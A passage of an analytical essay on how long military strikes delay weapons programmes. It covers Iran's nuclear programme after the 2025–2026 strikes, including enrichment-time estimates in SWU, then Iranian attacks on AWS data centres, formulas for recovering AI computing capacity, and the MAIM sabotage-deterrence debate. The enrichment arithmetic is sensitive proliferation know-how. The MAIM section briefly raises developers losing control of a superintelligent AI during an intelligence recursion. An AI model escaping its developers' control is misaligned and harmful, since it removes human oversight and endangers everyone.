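| Natural uranium | About 6,000 kg | About 5,400 SWU | Over six years |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | About 580 kg | About 1,200 SWU | 17 months |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | About 49 kg | About 62 SWU | 27 days |

Enriching uranium to weapons grade from 60% takes little more than 1% of the work needed to do it from natural uranium. In practice it would take longer than calculated, because engineers would have to connect and test the cascade, and small cascades are inefficient. Even if it took four times as long, Iran would have enough material for one bomb in under four months.

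Counting destroyed centrifuges is misleading. If the strikes destroyed 99% of the 18,000 that were running, the remaining 180 would be enough for a cascade. If those were all old IR-1s, at about 0.9 SWU a year each, enrichment would take four to five months. Iran would more likely use its idle machines, and it would need only about 4% of them.

However, Iran needs both the gas and a working cascade somewhere that nobody bombs. In the invented timetable above, stock and a spare plant together cut the delay far more than either did alone, and the same applies here. If Iran had the centrifuges but not the stock, it would need a mill or a store of yellowcake, a conversion plant and years of enrichment, unless it could use its low-enriched uranium, which inspectors have also lost track of. If it had the stock but no centrifuges, it could in theory make a weapon from the 60% uranium, but the weapon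 would be larger and harder to deliver.

### The tunnels at Isfahan

Much of the stock is probably in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. On 9 June 2025, four days before the war, satellite images showed a truck taking 18 blue containers into the tunnels. CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu*, a Vietnamese summary of reports by the Associated Press and Reuters, says the IAEA suspects the containers held highly enriched uranium. The agency thinks the tunnels could hold more than 200 kg of the 60% material, enough for four or five bombs. Some of the rest may be at Natanz, and the strikes may have destroyed some.

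Grossi called this his best estimate, because inspectors have not been able to check whether the uranium is there or their seals are intact. In March 2026 he said that the agency had seen no sign that anyone had moved the uranium since the attacks.

According to ECFR, American intelligence agencies watch the site and have high confidence that they would detect an attempt to dig out the uranium. If they are right, the stock is much less useful to Iran than its size suggests, because starting to dig would invite another attack. But the United States would have to keep up both the surveillance and the threat of attack for as long as the uranium stays there. Removing it by force would be very difficult to do safely without Iranian help.

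Surveillance of Isfahan also does not cover uranium stored elsewhere. ECFR acknowledges that Iran may have moved some of the stock to unknown sites before or during the June bombing. Iran would need only about a ninth of the stock for one weapon, and the truck at Isfahan shows how easily such a quantity can be moved, unlike an enrichment hall.

### Estimates of the delay

Officials and experts have estimated the delay to Iran's programme at between a few months and three years. A preliminary report from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days of the American raids, suggested a few months. On 2 July 2025 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said one to two years.

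The most informative figure, from a May 2026 Reuters report, is the time Iran would need to make a finished bomb, not just the material for one. Slattery and colleagues wrote that the time needed "to build a nuclear weapon" had not changed since summer 2025. According to Stezhensky's summary of the report, *U.S. strikes leave Iran’s nuclear timeline largely intact, intelligence finds*, two sources said that before June 2025 Iran could probably have enriched the uranium and assembled a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards the estimate was nine to twelve months.

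The attacks therefore added about six months to the timeline. Reuters wrote that they had pushed it back "to up to a year", which describes the new total but is easily misread as a delay of a year.

| Date | Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency, preliminary | A few months | Setback to the programme, goal unstated |
| July 2025 | Pentagon | One to two years | Setback to the programme, goal unstated |
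| Summer 2025, unchanged in May 2026 | US intelligence, from Slattery and colleagues | Nine to twelve months, up from three to six | Time to enrich uranium and assemble a bomb, once leaders decide to |
| June 2026 | Albright, from Iran International | At least a year, up from "within months" | Time to attempt a bomb, with less chance of success |
| November 2026 | Asculai, from Israel National News | Perhaps no more than another two or three years | Delay from the military damage, goal unstated |

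Albright and the American analysts disagree less than they appear to, since both now estimate that Iran would need around a year to build a bomb. The main difference is that Albright doubts Iran would succeed, while the official figure does not account for the possibility of failure.

The longer estimates may describe the time Iran would need to rebuild a conversion plant, make thousands of centrifuges and start up a new enrichment hall, which could plausibly take two or three years. Iran would have to do all of that to restore its old capacity, or to make a bomb without the 60% stock. If it could reach the stock, it could skip most of those steps for a first weapon. Neither Parnell nor Asculai explained his figure this way, so this is a guess, but it would allow both the short and long estimates to be correct. It would also mean that the plants' destruction mainly limits how many bombs Iran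 could make, because the stock would be enough for only nine or ten and any more would require rebuilding nearly everything the strikes destroyed.

The pre-war estimate of three to six months is surprisingly short, given that in April 2022 a State Department official had put the work on the weapon alone at roughly a year. Either analysts thought Iran had made progress since then, or they were now assuming a cruder device, perhaps one too big for a missile. If they were assuming a cruder device, the estimates are little guide to when Iran could have had a usable warhead, and the strikes on weapons research might have delayed one by more than six months.

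Two months of war in 2026 did not change the estimate of nine to twelve months, partly because some of the strikes hit facilities that were not on the critical path. While the 60% stock exists, Iran does not need a mill or a heavy-water plant to make a first bomb, so destroying Ardakan and hitting Khondab again delayed steps that already had a great deal of slack. The 2026 strikes also hit places connected with weapons research, which should be on the critical path. Perhaps analysts thought this research could move to ordinary workshops, or perhaps the strikes caused a delay of a few weeks, which is too short to show in such a wide range.

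Iran is not known to have decided to build a bomb, so no one can say how long the strikes have delayed an actual bomb, or whether Iran would have built one without them.

### Pickaxe Mountain

The most closely watched building site in Iran is Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometres from the Natanz plant. Iran has been digging there since before either war to replace the assembly hall that burned in 2020. Iran has always described the site as a plant for making centrifuges, but Western intelligence agencies suspect that it will also contain an undeclared enrichment plant, according to FDD's *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026). FDD, a Washington institute that campaigns for pressure on Iran, says the site is deeper than Fordow and might withstand air strikes.

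Three months after the June war, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso judged in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that work there was in its late stages, and they saw no expansion or acceleration. They did not think the work would let Iran quickly rebuild what it had lost. That autumn, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) offered at least three explanations for the work, the first being that Iran was finishing the assembly plant it had originally planned.

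*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more construction at the site in 2026 than at any earlier time. Bermudez and two colleagues at CSIS combined six years of radar and optical satellite images. The radar works through cloud and at night, and shows walls and packed roads as bright against the dark desert. According to OKDiario's *Ni las bombas ni el acuerdo con EEUU lo han frenado*, they found that Iran excavated from 2020 to April 2024, did much less until January 2026, and has since used all the site's roads heavily. Workers have strengthened the tunnel entrances, paved roads and cleared away heaps of excavated rock.

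The CSIS team takes the clearing of rock as a sign that workers have mostly stopped digging and are probably building inside. They could not tell from the images whether the tunnels contain centrifuges. Israeli intelligence reportedly told Washington that Iran had moved centrifuges and parts into the mountain in autumn 2025, but nobody has published evidence for this.

It is unclear how much of this is a response to the strikes. Iran chose the site because of suspected sabotage in 2020, and would probably have finished it even without the strikes. The surge began about seven months after the June war and shortly before the second one. That timing fits a decision to replace the bombed workshops, but it also fits a project that had reached the stage of fitting out the interior. The strikes may well have changed what Iran plans to put there. Even if the mountain will hold only an assembly plant,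 as Iran says, the plant would restore Iran's ability to make centrifuges in a place that bombs may not reach. Iran could then install the machines almost anywhere.

### Rebuilding, observed and suspected

On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that "since June 2025, we have not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" the damaged facilities. *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes*, an Associated Press report carried by Business Standard, says his finding covers the damage from both years. In written testimony earlier that year, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had reached a similar conclusion about enrichment, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*.

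Jack Keane, a retired American general, said on Fox News in October that Iran is rebuilding. Hindustan Times' *Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites despite diplomacy* supports this claim mainly with the activity at Pickaxe Mountain and work at missile and drone plants. Nobody has bombed Pickaxe Mountain, so construction there is consistent with Grossi's statement that the IAEA has seen no repairs anywhere, and missile plants are outside his remit. Israel said it had detected repairs at the heavy-water plant at Khondab before it attacked again in March 2026, which is harder to reconcile with Grossi's statement. Either could be wrong, because Israel was justifying an attack and the IAEA was observing from a distance.

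| Place | What outsiders have observed | What they only suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz and Fordow | No repairs | – |
| Khondab | No repairs, according to the IAEA | Repairs before March 2026, according to Israel |
| Pickaxe Mountain | Heavy construction in 2026 | Centrifuges or an enrichment plant inside |
| Isfahan tunnels | Containers going in before the war | The 60% stock and the new enrichment plant |
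| Mojdeh, near Tehran | Clearing-up after strikes in March 2026 | A continuing nuclear role |
| Behjatabad | A road, tunnels and the start of a fence | Any nuclear purpose |

Behjatabad, the newest entry, is almost exactly midway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Visible work began there in December 2025, six months after the first war, according to *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026). Albright's institute drew attention to the site in November 2026 and said its purpose was unclear. Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, thinks it could be a missile base, because its position and tunnel entrances resemble those of other bases. The timing is consistent with Iran starting a new nuclear site because of the strikes, but so far the only evidence that the site is nuclear is its location.

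On this evidence, nobody has observed Iran replacing a destroyed step in its nuclear programme. Iran declared the new plant at Isfahan before the strikes began, so it would not count as a response to them. The plant more closely resembles the hypothetical timetable's second route, which the state had already started. If it contains working centrifuges, it could shorten the delay more than anything Iran has begun since the strikes.

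Iran apparently made no repairs to the bombed halls in the eight months between the June 2025 war and the next one, which is surprising. In April 2021 workers at Natanz replaced damaged cables within nine days. The damage was far worse in 2025, but a government in a hurry would at least have started. Iran's leaders may have expected the attackers to return, as Assad perhaps did after Al Kibar, or they may have been saving money or hoping for an agreement. Supporters of strikes can fairly count the lack of repairs as a growing delay. But if Iran gave up on the old halls because it was building smaller ones at unmonitored sites, the strikes would have redirected the programme.

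### What inspectors can no longer see

Before June 2025, inspectors regularly measured Iran's declared uranium. The war interrupted that work. Since February 2026 they have inspected only the Bushehr power plant, according to a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany quoted in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The statement also says that the IAEA had lacked continuous knowledge of the highly enriched stock for about 18 months. If inspectors return, they will have to measure what they find and work out what happened in the gap. They may never fully account for the stock if the bombing destroyed some of it.

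According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, Grossi said on 18 November that his agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it. Iran first objected that the bombed sites were unsafe, and an agreement signed in Cairo in 2025 dealt with contamination and similar dangers. Iran now wants a wider political settlement before inspectors return. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would get no access until the war had ended for good and the other side had met Iran's conditions. He suspected that the requests to visit damaged sites were meant to reveal how well American weapons had worked.

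This suspicion is self-serving but not absurd, since an inspector's report on a half-collapsed hall would help a planner choose the next bomb. Iran, Russia and China say inspections can fully resume only after attacks and threats of attack stop. The four Western governments reply that no technical obstacle remains and that a state may not suspend its treaty obligations on its own. In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for failing to comply.

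Iran's case strongly supports the critics' claim that bombing a state makes its programme harder to monitor. Inspectors were due at the new Isfahan plant on the day the war began, and seventeen months later they still did not know where it was. Iran had already reduced their access in 2021, so they might have missed some activity even without the war, but it is hard to believe that they would have lost track of the whole stock of 60% enriched uranium. Spies and satellites make up for some of the lost access. Israel's ability to find and kill scientists suggests that it has good sources inside the programme, but those sources cannot weigh cylinders of uranium gas to verify the stock, as inspectors can.

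Poor information can also make a programme look more dangerous than it is, as happened with Iraq after inspectors left in 1998. In Iran, a tunnel of unknown purpose now tends to look like an enrichment plant. An attacker might then bomb a missile base after mistaking it for an enrichment plant, or miss a small workshop that looks unimportant.

### The argument over leaving the treaty

Within days of Israel's first attack in June 2025, Iran's foreign ministry said members of parliament were preparing a bill to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parliament instead passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and Iran was still in the treaty in November 2026. Under Article X, a member may leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

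Iranians who want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty can argue that their country accepted inspections and was still bombed by two nuclear-armed states, one of which, Israel, has never joined the treaty. They can add that inspectors' reports helped to justify the attacks and may have helped to plan them. In their view, the strikes have removed the main reason to stay, which was that membership offered some protection.

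The case for staying in the NPT is more practical. Iran already keeps inspectors out of everything except Bushehr, so leaving would gain it little secrecy. Giving notice of withdrawal would look like announcing a plan to build a bomb, and would give the attackers three months' warning. It would also embarrass Russia and China, which defend Iran partly by citing its rights as a member. Grossi said withdrawal was a sovereign decision but would not be a wise one.

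Khamenei's death may have strengthened the first group. He had said publicly for years that Islam forbids nuclear weapons, and American intelligence believed that building a bomb would require his approval. Whoever makes that decision now has seen two wars in nine months, and would know that nobody has bombed North Korea since it left the treaty and tested a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer describes the same hardening of resolve in Iraq after 1981.

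Iran's leaders have so far hardened their bargaining position more visibly than their nuclear policy. In November 2026 Foreign Minister Araqchi called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line", according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran. He might want to keep the uranium for a weapon, or because it is the most valuable thing Iran has left to trade. The lack of a visible decision in Tehran after eighteen months is only mildly reassuring, because Saddam ordered a secret programme within about three months of the Osirak raid and outsiders learned its full extent only ten years later.

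## How destroyed computing capacity is replaced

In the second war with Iran, drones also hit large commercial data centres. On 1 March 2026, a day after the American and Israeli attack began, Iranian drones struck two buildings in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage over the internet. Another drone landed near an AWS building in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

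### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage. AWS divides each region into availability zones, separated so that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans could not cope with losing two zones at once.

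AWS's first estimate of the repair time was far too short. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a log that the database company kept for customers using the damaged sites, records the estimate on 2 March as "at least a day". By 30 April AWS expected repairs to take several months.

Iran attacked again. Damage to a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline, and The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026) reports that the Guards announced another attack there on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Iranian state media claimed cruise missiles had "destroyed" the Bahrain site. The United States has attacked a data centre in Iran, and Egypt Independent reports that the two countries have hit at least five data centres in total.

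On 15 September AWS said that it could not recover data its customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones, and that it was still working on the other two zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that AWS promised further news about the UAE "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027, but gave no date for reopening either region. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, found more than 130 services still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, with five restored in each.

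Most customers had left by then. According to AWS, they restored backups in other regions or copied the data they could still reach. The ride-hailing company Careem moved overnight and announced a full recovery the next day, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech summary of other outlets' reporting. Some customers waited too long. On 2 March MongoDB still listed waiting for repairs as one of three options. By 26 March it was urging customers to leave, and by 1 April its customers could no longer move their work out of Bahrain.

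The buildings stayed out of service for more than six months, but most of the work resumed elsewhere, in at least one case within a day. Judging the delay by the state of the buildings would have greatly overestimated it.

The length of the outage is also a poor guide to how long such repairs take in peacetime. Renewed attacks interrupted the work, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment, according to Centrum.cz. Amazon may also have had little reason to hurry, since most of its customers had left and it planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mainly in new infrastructure.

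### Building in the Gulf after the strikes

Before the war, the UAE planned a single AI campus near Abu Dhabi that would draw up to 5 gigawatts of power. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was quietly revising the plan (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026) describes the new version as a network of smaller sites with some underground facilities, air defences, and duplicate power and cooling. The government has not settled the plan, and work continues on the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE.

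Oracle, another American cloud company, has added data centres in the region since the spring. An Oracle executive said the company was reluctant to reveal all their locations, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). Owners of data centres have thus begun to disperse, bury and hide them, much as critics of preventive strikes expect governments to do with their nuclear facilities after an attack.

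It is less clear whether the attacks have frightened investors away. Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted in Hindustan Times, compared data centres to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, where hitting a couple of vessels is enough to keep the rest away. According to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), work on more than $100 billion of major AI projects has so far continued without broad stoppages, despite much higher insurance costs. But companies had committed to many of these projects before the war. Microsoft announced more than $10 billion of Gulf investment in September, of which only $2 billion was new. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several developers had become more cautious about making further commitments, and the Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the UAE campus.

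Iran continues to threaten American-linked data centres in the region. In late November Mohsen Rezaei, who heads its Supreme National Security Council, said that attacks on them could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). About half a dozen analysts consulted by CNN disagreed. They expected broad, sustained attacks to seriously damage Gulf economies but do little harm to the American one, because data centres and networks elsewhere could take over much of the work (Știrile ProTV, *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*).

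### From cloud services to AI training

An AI developer might find it harder to recover from a strike than Amazon's customers did. Those customers ran many separate, mostly small jobs, which AWS could fit into its other regions. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together on one calculation, and few companies have that many idle. AI data centres also tend to be far larger than the sites Iran hit, and each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion. Amazon lost a small part of a worldwide network, but an attacker trying to stop an AI programme would want to destroy most of the programme's computing power.

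Training is in some ways easier to move than a service such as a banking app. Engineers can pause a training run, move it to another continent and resume it weeks later. A banking app has to work at all hours, and the law may require the bank to keep its data in the country. The UAE had to let some organisations send data abroad while AWS made repairs.

Iran was also not trying to slow anyone's AI development. A state would be trying to do that under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The Amazon case shows how a company restores a service, but not how long a strike would delay an AI programme, because there was no AI goal to delay.

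### Copies of the model

A developer that loses a data centre can still have the AI model it trained there, because a model is a file that can be stored elsewhere, whereas a state that loses its enriched uranium has to make more. A model with a trillion weights, the numbers that training produces, takes up about 2 terabytes at 2 bytes per weight, which fits on one large storage drive.

Engineers also save copies of an unfinished model during training. These take up several times more space than the finished model but are just as easy to duplicate. If the latest copy is also stored at another site, a strike during training destroys only the work done since it was saved. Some of Amazon's customers in Bahrain had not stored copies at another site, and a developer worried about theft might deliberately keep very few.

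Surviving model weights are less useful than surviving enriched uranium in one respect, because a developer needs chips to run the model or train a better one. A developer with the weights but no chips keeps its past progress but cannot add to it.

### Chips, buildings and power

Large AI developers normally have chips on order when a strike happens, and those chips keep arriving unless the supplier or its government stops them. Chips are easier to replace than Iran's centrifuges, which Iran had to build in workshops that the attackers also bombed. The main risk is that the supplier will not replace what was destroyed, as happened to Iraq when France never rebuilt the Osirak reactor after the 1981 strike.

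The UAE shows how much replacing destroyed chips depends on relations with the country that supplies them. Nearly all the advanced AI chips the UAE can buy come from Nvidia, an American company. In July 2026, four months after the first strikes on Amazon, the United States made those chips easier for the UAE to obtain. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that the country's two main AI computing companies, G42 and Core42, may now buy them without an export licence until 6 April 2027. After that they will have to apply for approval unless they have become American companies, a condition the rule does not define. An attacked ally may therefore get replacements quickly, while a state the United States regards as a rival may get none.

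New chips also need a building with power and cooling. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will have taken about three years, from the purchase of the land in mid-2023 to completion in 2026. Getting electricity can take as long. In the United States, projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting to connect to the grid, and a new AI campus can wait years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025.

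The UAE can move faster because state-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together. One solar and battery project there should supply a gigawatt around the clock from 2027.

These times matter less to an owner that has other buildings with spare power, since it can install chips there as they arrive. Owners can also stockpile spare parts, as some security analysts recommend. Germany's stocks of bearings kept its factories going in 1943. An owner has to pay for both precautions before it knows whether anyone will attack.

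### Training at several sites

A developer can also reduce its losses by spreading its chips across several sites. In one common training method, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the data. The groups combine their results after every step. Adding groups speeds up training. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) gives the example of a model that takes a month to train on 10,000 chips and three days on 100,000.

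If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of the larger cluster, the surviving chips could still train that model in a month, but only if their owner used them for nothing else. Any forecast of the delay therefore depends partly on how owners would reallocate their surviving chips.

Lockwood helped to run one of Microsoft's largest training clusters and now works for VAST, a data-storage company. He argues that developers no longer need giant sites, based partly on records he had seen of a couple of dozen training runs. He thinks most of those runs used moderately sized clusters for hours or days. If he is right, a developer could continue most of its work after losing its biggest site. But he admits that his account mixes fact, extrapolation and opinion. Microsoft and Amazon are also still building enormous clusters. He attributes this mostly to money and plans they had already committed, but they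 may also know of uses for such clusters that he doesn't.

Microsoft intends to train models across several distant regions at once. This can reduce performance, because large runs work best when the chips are close together. The National adds that every extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. As with the dispersal of German bearing production, the owner accepts a somewhat less efficient system so that no single attack can stop it.

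### Getting more from fewer chips

A programme that has lost chips can also try to make do with fewer. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, a trend called algorithmic efficiency. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) put many models and tests on a single scale and found a faster rate that was still broadly consistent with earlier work.

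At the eight-month rate, a developer that lost 90% of its chips and replaced none would need about 27 months to match its old results with the remaining tenth. The range of five to fourteen months gives a delay of between 17 months and almost four years. Efficiency gains alone would therefore make up for lost chips slowly, though they would add to the benefit of any new hardware.

Even these figures may be too optimistic for a programme with few chips left. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations since 2012 and found that much of the gain came from methods that help more as training gets larger. Small models improved far more slowly, so a developer reduced to small training runs might miss most of the average gain. Researchers also need chips to test new methods, so a strike could slow the discovery of the better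 algorithms the programme would need to make up for its lost chips.

Sometimes a new method helps much more than expected from the average trend. Lockwood contrasts two OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025. One was a huge model trained on a new supercomputer, which OpenAI withdrew within months. The other was OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering and impressed users far more. He infers from public clues that OpenAI trained the reasoning model on a smaller, older machine. If so, developing the new method was similar to finding a second route, except that a new AI method can spread to every developer at once, including the attacker's own developers.

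Efficiency improvements also complicate the measurement of delay. Most would have come without a strike, so they would have sped up an undamaged programme too. They help a damaged programme get back to where it was, but it makes up lost time only through improvements it would not have developed or used without the strike.

### A strike on a growing stock of chips

The biggest difference between AI computing and most nuclear programmes is how fast it grows. Suppose a state has computing capacity C and plans to multiply it by g every year. After t years it would have C·gᵗ. An attacker destroys a fraction f of the capacity at the start, but the state goes on adding chips in the amounts it had planned and never specifically replaces the ones it lost. After t years it then has

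capacity = C · (gᵗ − f)

Without the strike, the state would reach M times its original capacity when gᵗ = M, which takes ln(M)/ln(g) years. After the strike it has to wait until gᵗ = M + f, which takes ln(M + f)/ln(g) years. Subtracting one from the other gives the delay:

delay = ln(1 + f/M) / ln(g) years

If capacity triples every year and the attacker destroys 90% of it, the state needs about seven months to regain its original capacity (M = 1). It reaches ten times that capacity only about four weeks later than it would have without the attack. The table gives other cases, all with invented growth rates.

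| Yearly growth (g) | Share destroyed (f) | Delay to original level, M = 1 (months) | Delay to 3 times that level (months) | Delay to 10 times that level (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 4.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 90% | 7.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 90% | 11.1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 19.0 | 7.8 | 2.6 |

The delay shrinks for more distant goals because the attacker destroyed a fixed number of chips, while the state installs a larger number each year. By the time the state has ten times its original capacity, it installs as many chips in a month as it lost in the strike. Nuclear programmes have usually grown much more slowly, which is partly why losing one plant could delay them by years.

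A single strike could therefore be of some use to an attacker who wants to prevent a specific training run in the next few months, but if deliveries continue, it would do very little to keep a rival from a level of computing that is two years away.

That condition is the formula's weakest assumption. The strike might frighten investors, lead a supplier to cancel orders or destroy the buildings meant for the new chips. The state might also have been paying for new chips with money earned from the old ones. In the worst version of that case, the state keeps growing at the same yearly rate but starts from what survived. Its capacity is then C·(1 − f)·gᵗ, and the delay becomes

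delay = −ln(1 − f) / ln(g) years

With the same figures, this is about 25 months for any level at or above the original. Whether the state can pay for its planned chips without the destroyed ones therefore matters more than whether it loses half its chips or nine-tenths of them. Amazon could pay for new data centres from its worldwide business, so its case is much closer to the first formula. A young company with one large site would be closer to the second.

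The formula also treats all chips as interchangeable and counts computing power instead of what the resulting AI can do. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, a programme that loses 90% of its chips matches its old capability in a little under five months instead of seven. But its delay in reaching ten times that level, counted in effective computing power, rises from about four weeks to almost seven. This delay is longer because, with or without the loss, the programme reaches that level sooner, when it has added fewer new chips to make up for those it lost.

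The formula covers a single strike and assumes that the state neither speeds up nor abandons rebuilding afterwards. A government that doubled its orders could recover sooner than the table shows. An attacker that struck repeatedly, as the Allies did at Leuna, could keep capacity low for as long as it could find the sites.

### Why stopping chip production is different

Stopping the production of new chips breaks the condition on which the short delays depend. If no new chips arrive for h years and the planned deliveries then resume where they left off, the delay becomes

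delay = h + ln(1 + f/M) / ln(g) years

A halt in chip production causes the same delay however high the capacity target is. If capacity triples every year, a one-year halt that destroys no installed chips delays every higher level of capacity by a year. Losing 90% of the installed chips would delay reaching ten times the original capacity by only four weeks.

A halt in chip production takes effect slowly. The state keeps the chips it has and can go on training with them, so a halt would do little to stop a training run already under way. Chips in warehouses or in transit would postpone the effect further. Factories might also produce more than planned once they restarted, especially if customers had kept building data centres during the halt. The final delay could then be shorter than the halt itself.

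Chip factories are slow to replace. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. TSMC already knew how to make the chips, whereas a state making them for the first time would also have to learn how, and might be slowed by the same lack of tacit knowledge that slowed the builders of nuclear weapons.

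So few companies make these chips that a halt in production would affect almost everyone. The attacker and its allies would probably lose much of their own supply, as would makers of phones and other electronics that depend on the same factories. A strike on a rival's data centres mainly sets back the rival, whereas a halt in chip production could slow every competitor and leave their relative positions roughly unchanged.

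## How long strikes on computing would delay AI development

No state is publicly known to have attacked a data centre to slow a rival's AI programme, so estimates of the delay come from argument and modelling. Much of the argument concerns Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

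### The case for threatening sabotage

The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a state with sole control of such a system could quickly develop weapons that its rivals could not match, and might even find a way round their nuclear deterrents. The rivals could not trust a promise never to use these advantages, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as air strikes if necessary. A government that expected this sabotage would hold back its own project.

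The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A lead of a few months might then grow into a huge gap in capability. The developer might also lose control of the AI, which would threaten the developer's allies as well as its rivals.

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction rests on the view that states already have the means and the motive for such sabotage. The recommendation is that states make the standoff safer by discussing which projects would provoke an attack, letting each other verify what their data centres are doing, and not fortifying them so heavily that a rival panics.

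The proposal depends on AI projects being easy to damage and slow to repair. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. They consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax. They also say that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and that a developer could fix these weaknesses only by spending time and money it needs to keep up with competitors.

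Most of these points are about how easily an attacker could do damage. Only the one about chip supply bears on how long the damage would last, and it concerns future chips, not the ones already in a data centre. A large, expensive building is a convenient target, but an owner with others may lose little time if one is hit, as most of Amazon's customers found in 2026.

Critics had complained that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM threatens to stop a project before it finishes, rather than threatening retaliation as nuclear deterrence does, and they compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope to delay superintelligence "for some years", until states can agree on something easier to verify, so a temporary delay would count as a success. But the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's programme by only about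 six months, by American estimates, because the enriched uranium probably survived, and a trained AI model is even easier to preserve.

### Rebuilding, moving and stealing

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attack would succeed or have lasting effects. A developer could rebuild its data centre, move training to another one or spread it across many. A determined government could put its military AI work in hardened underground sites. An attacker unsure of success may not dare to strike, and the threat of a strike is a weak deterrent if the other side doubts it.

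They also note that a state falling behind could probably steal the leader's model. A commenter on their article treats theft as a form of sabotage, because the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's. That view is reasonable, and it implies that an attacker could get much of what it wants without delaying anybody. The thief would still need enough chips to run and improve the model.

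The same reply suggests that states might agree to keep their computing power concentrated, so that each project stays vulnerable. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review by Delaney, argues that someone who favours MAIM should build data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, whereas someone who wants the United States to race ahead should fortify its data centres and learn to train models across many sites before any attack. The delay from a strike would therefore depend partly on construction decisions made years earlier, much as it does for a weapons programme that already has a second route under way.

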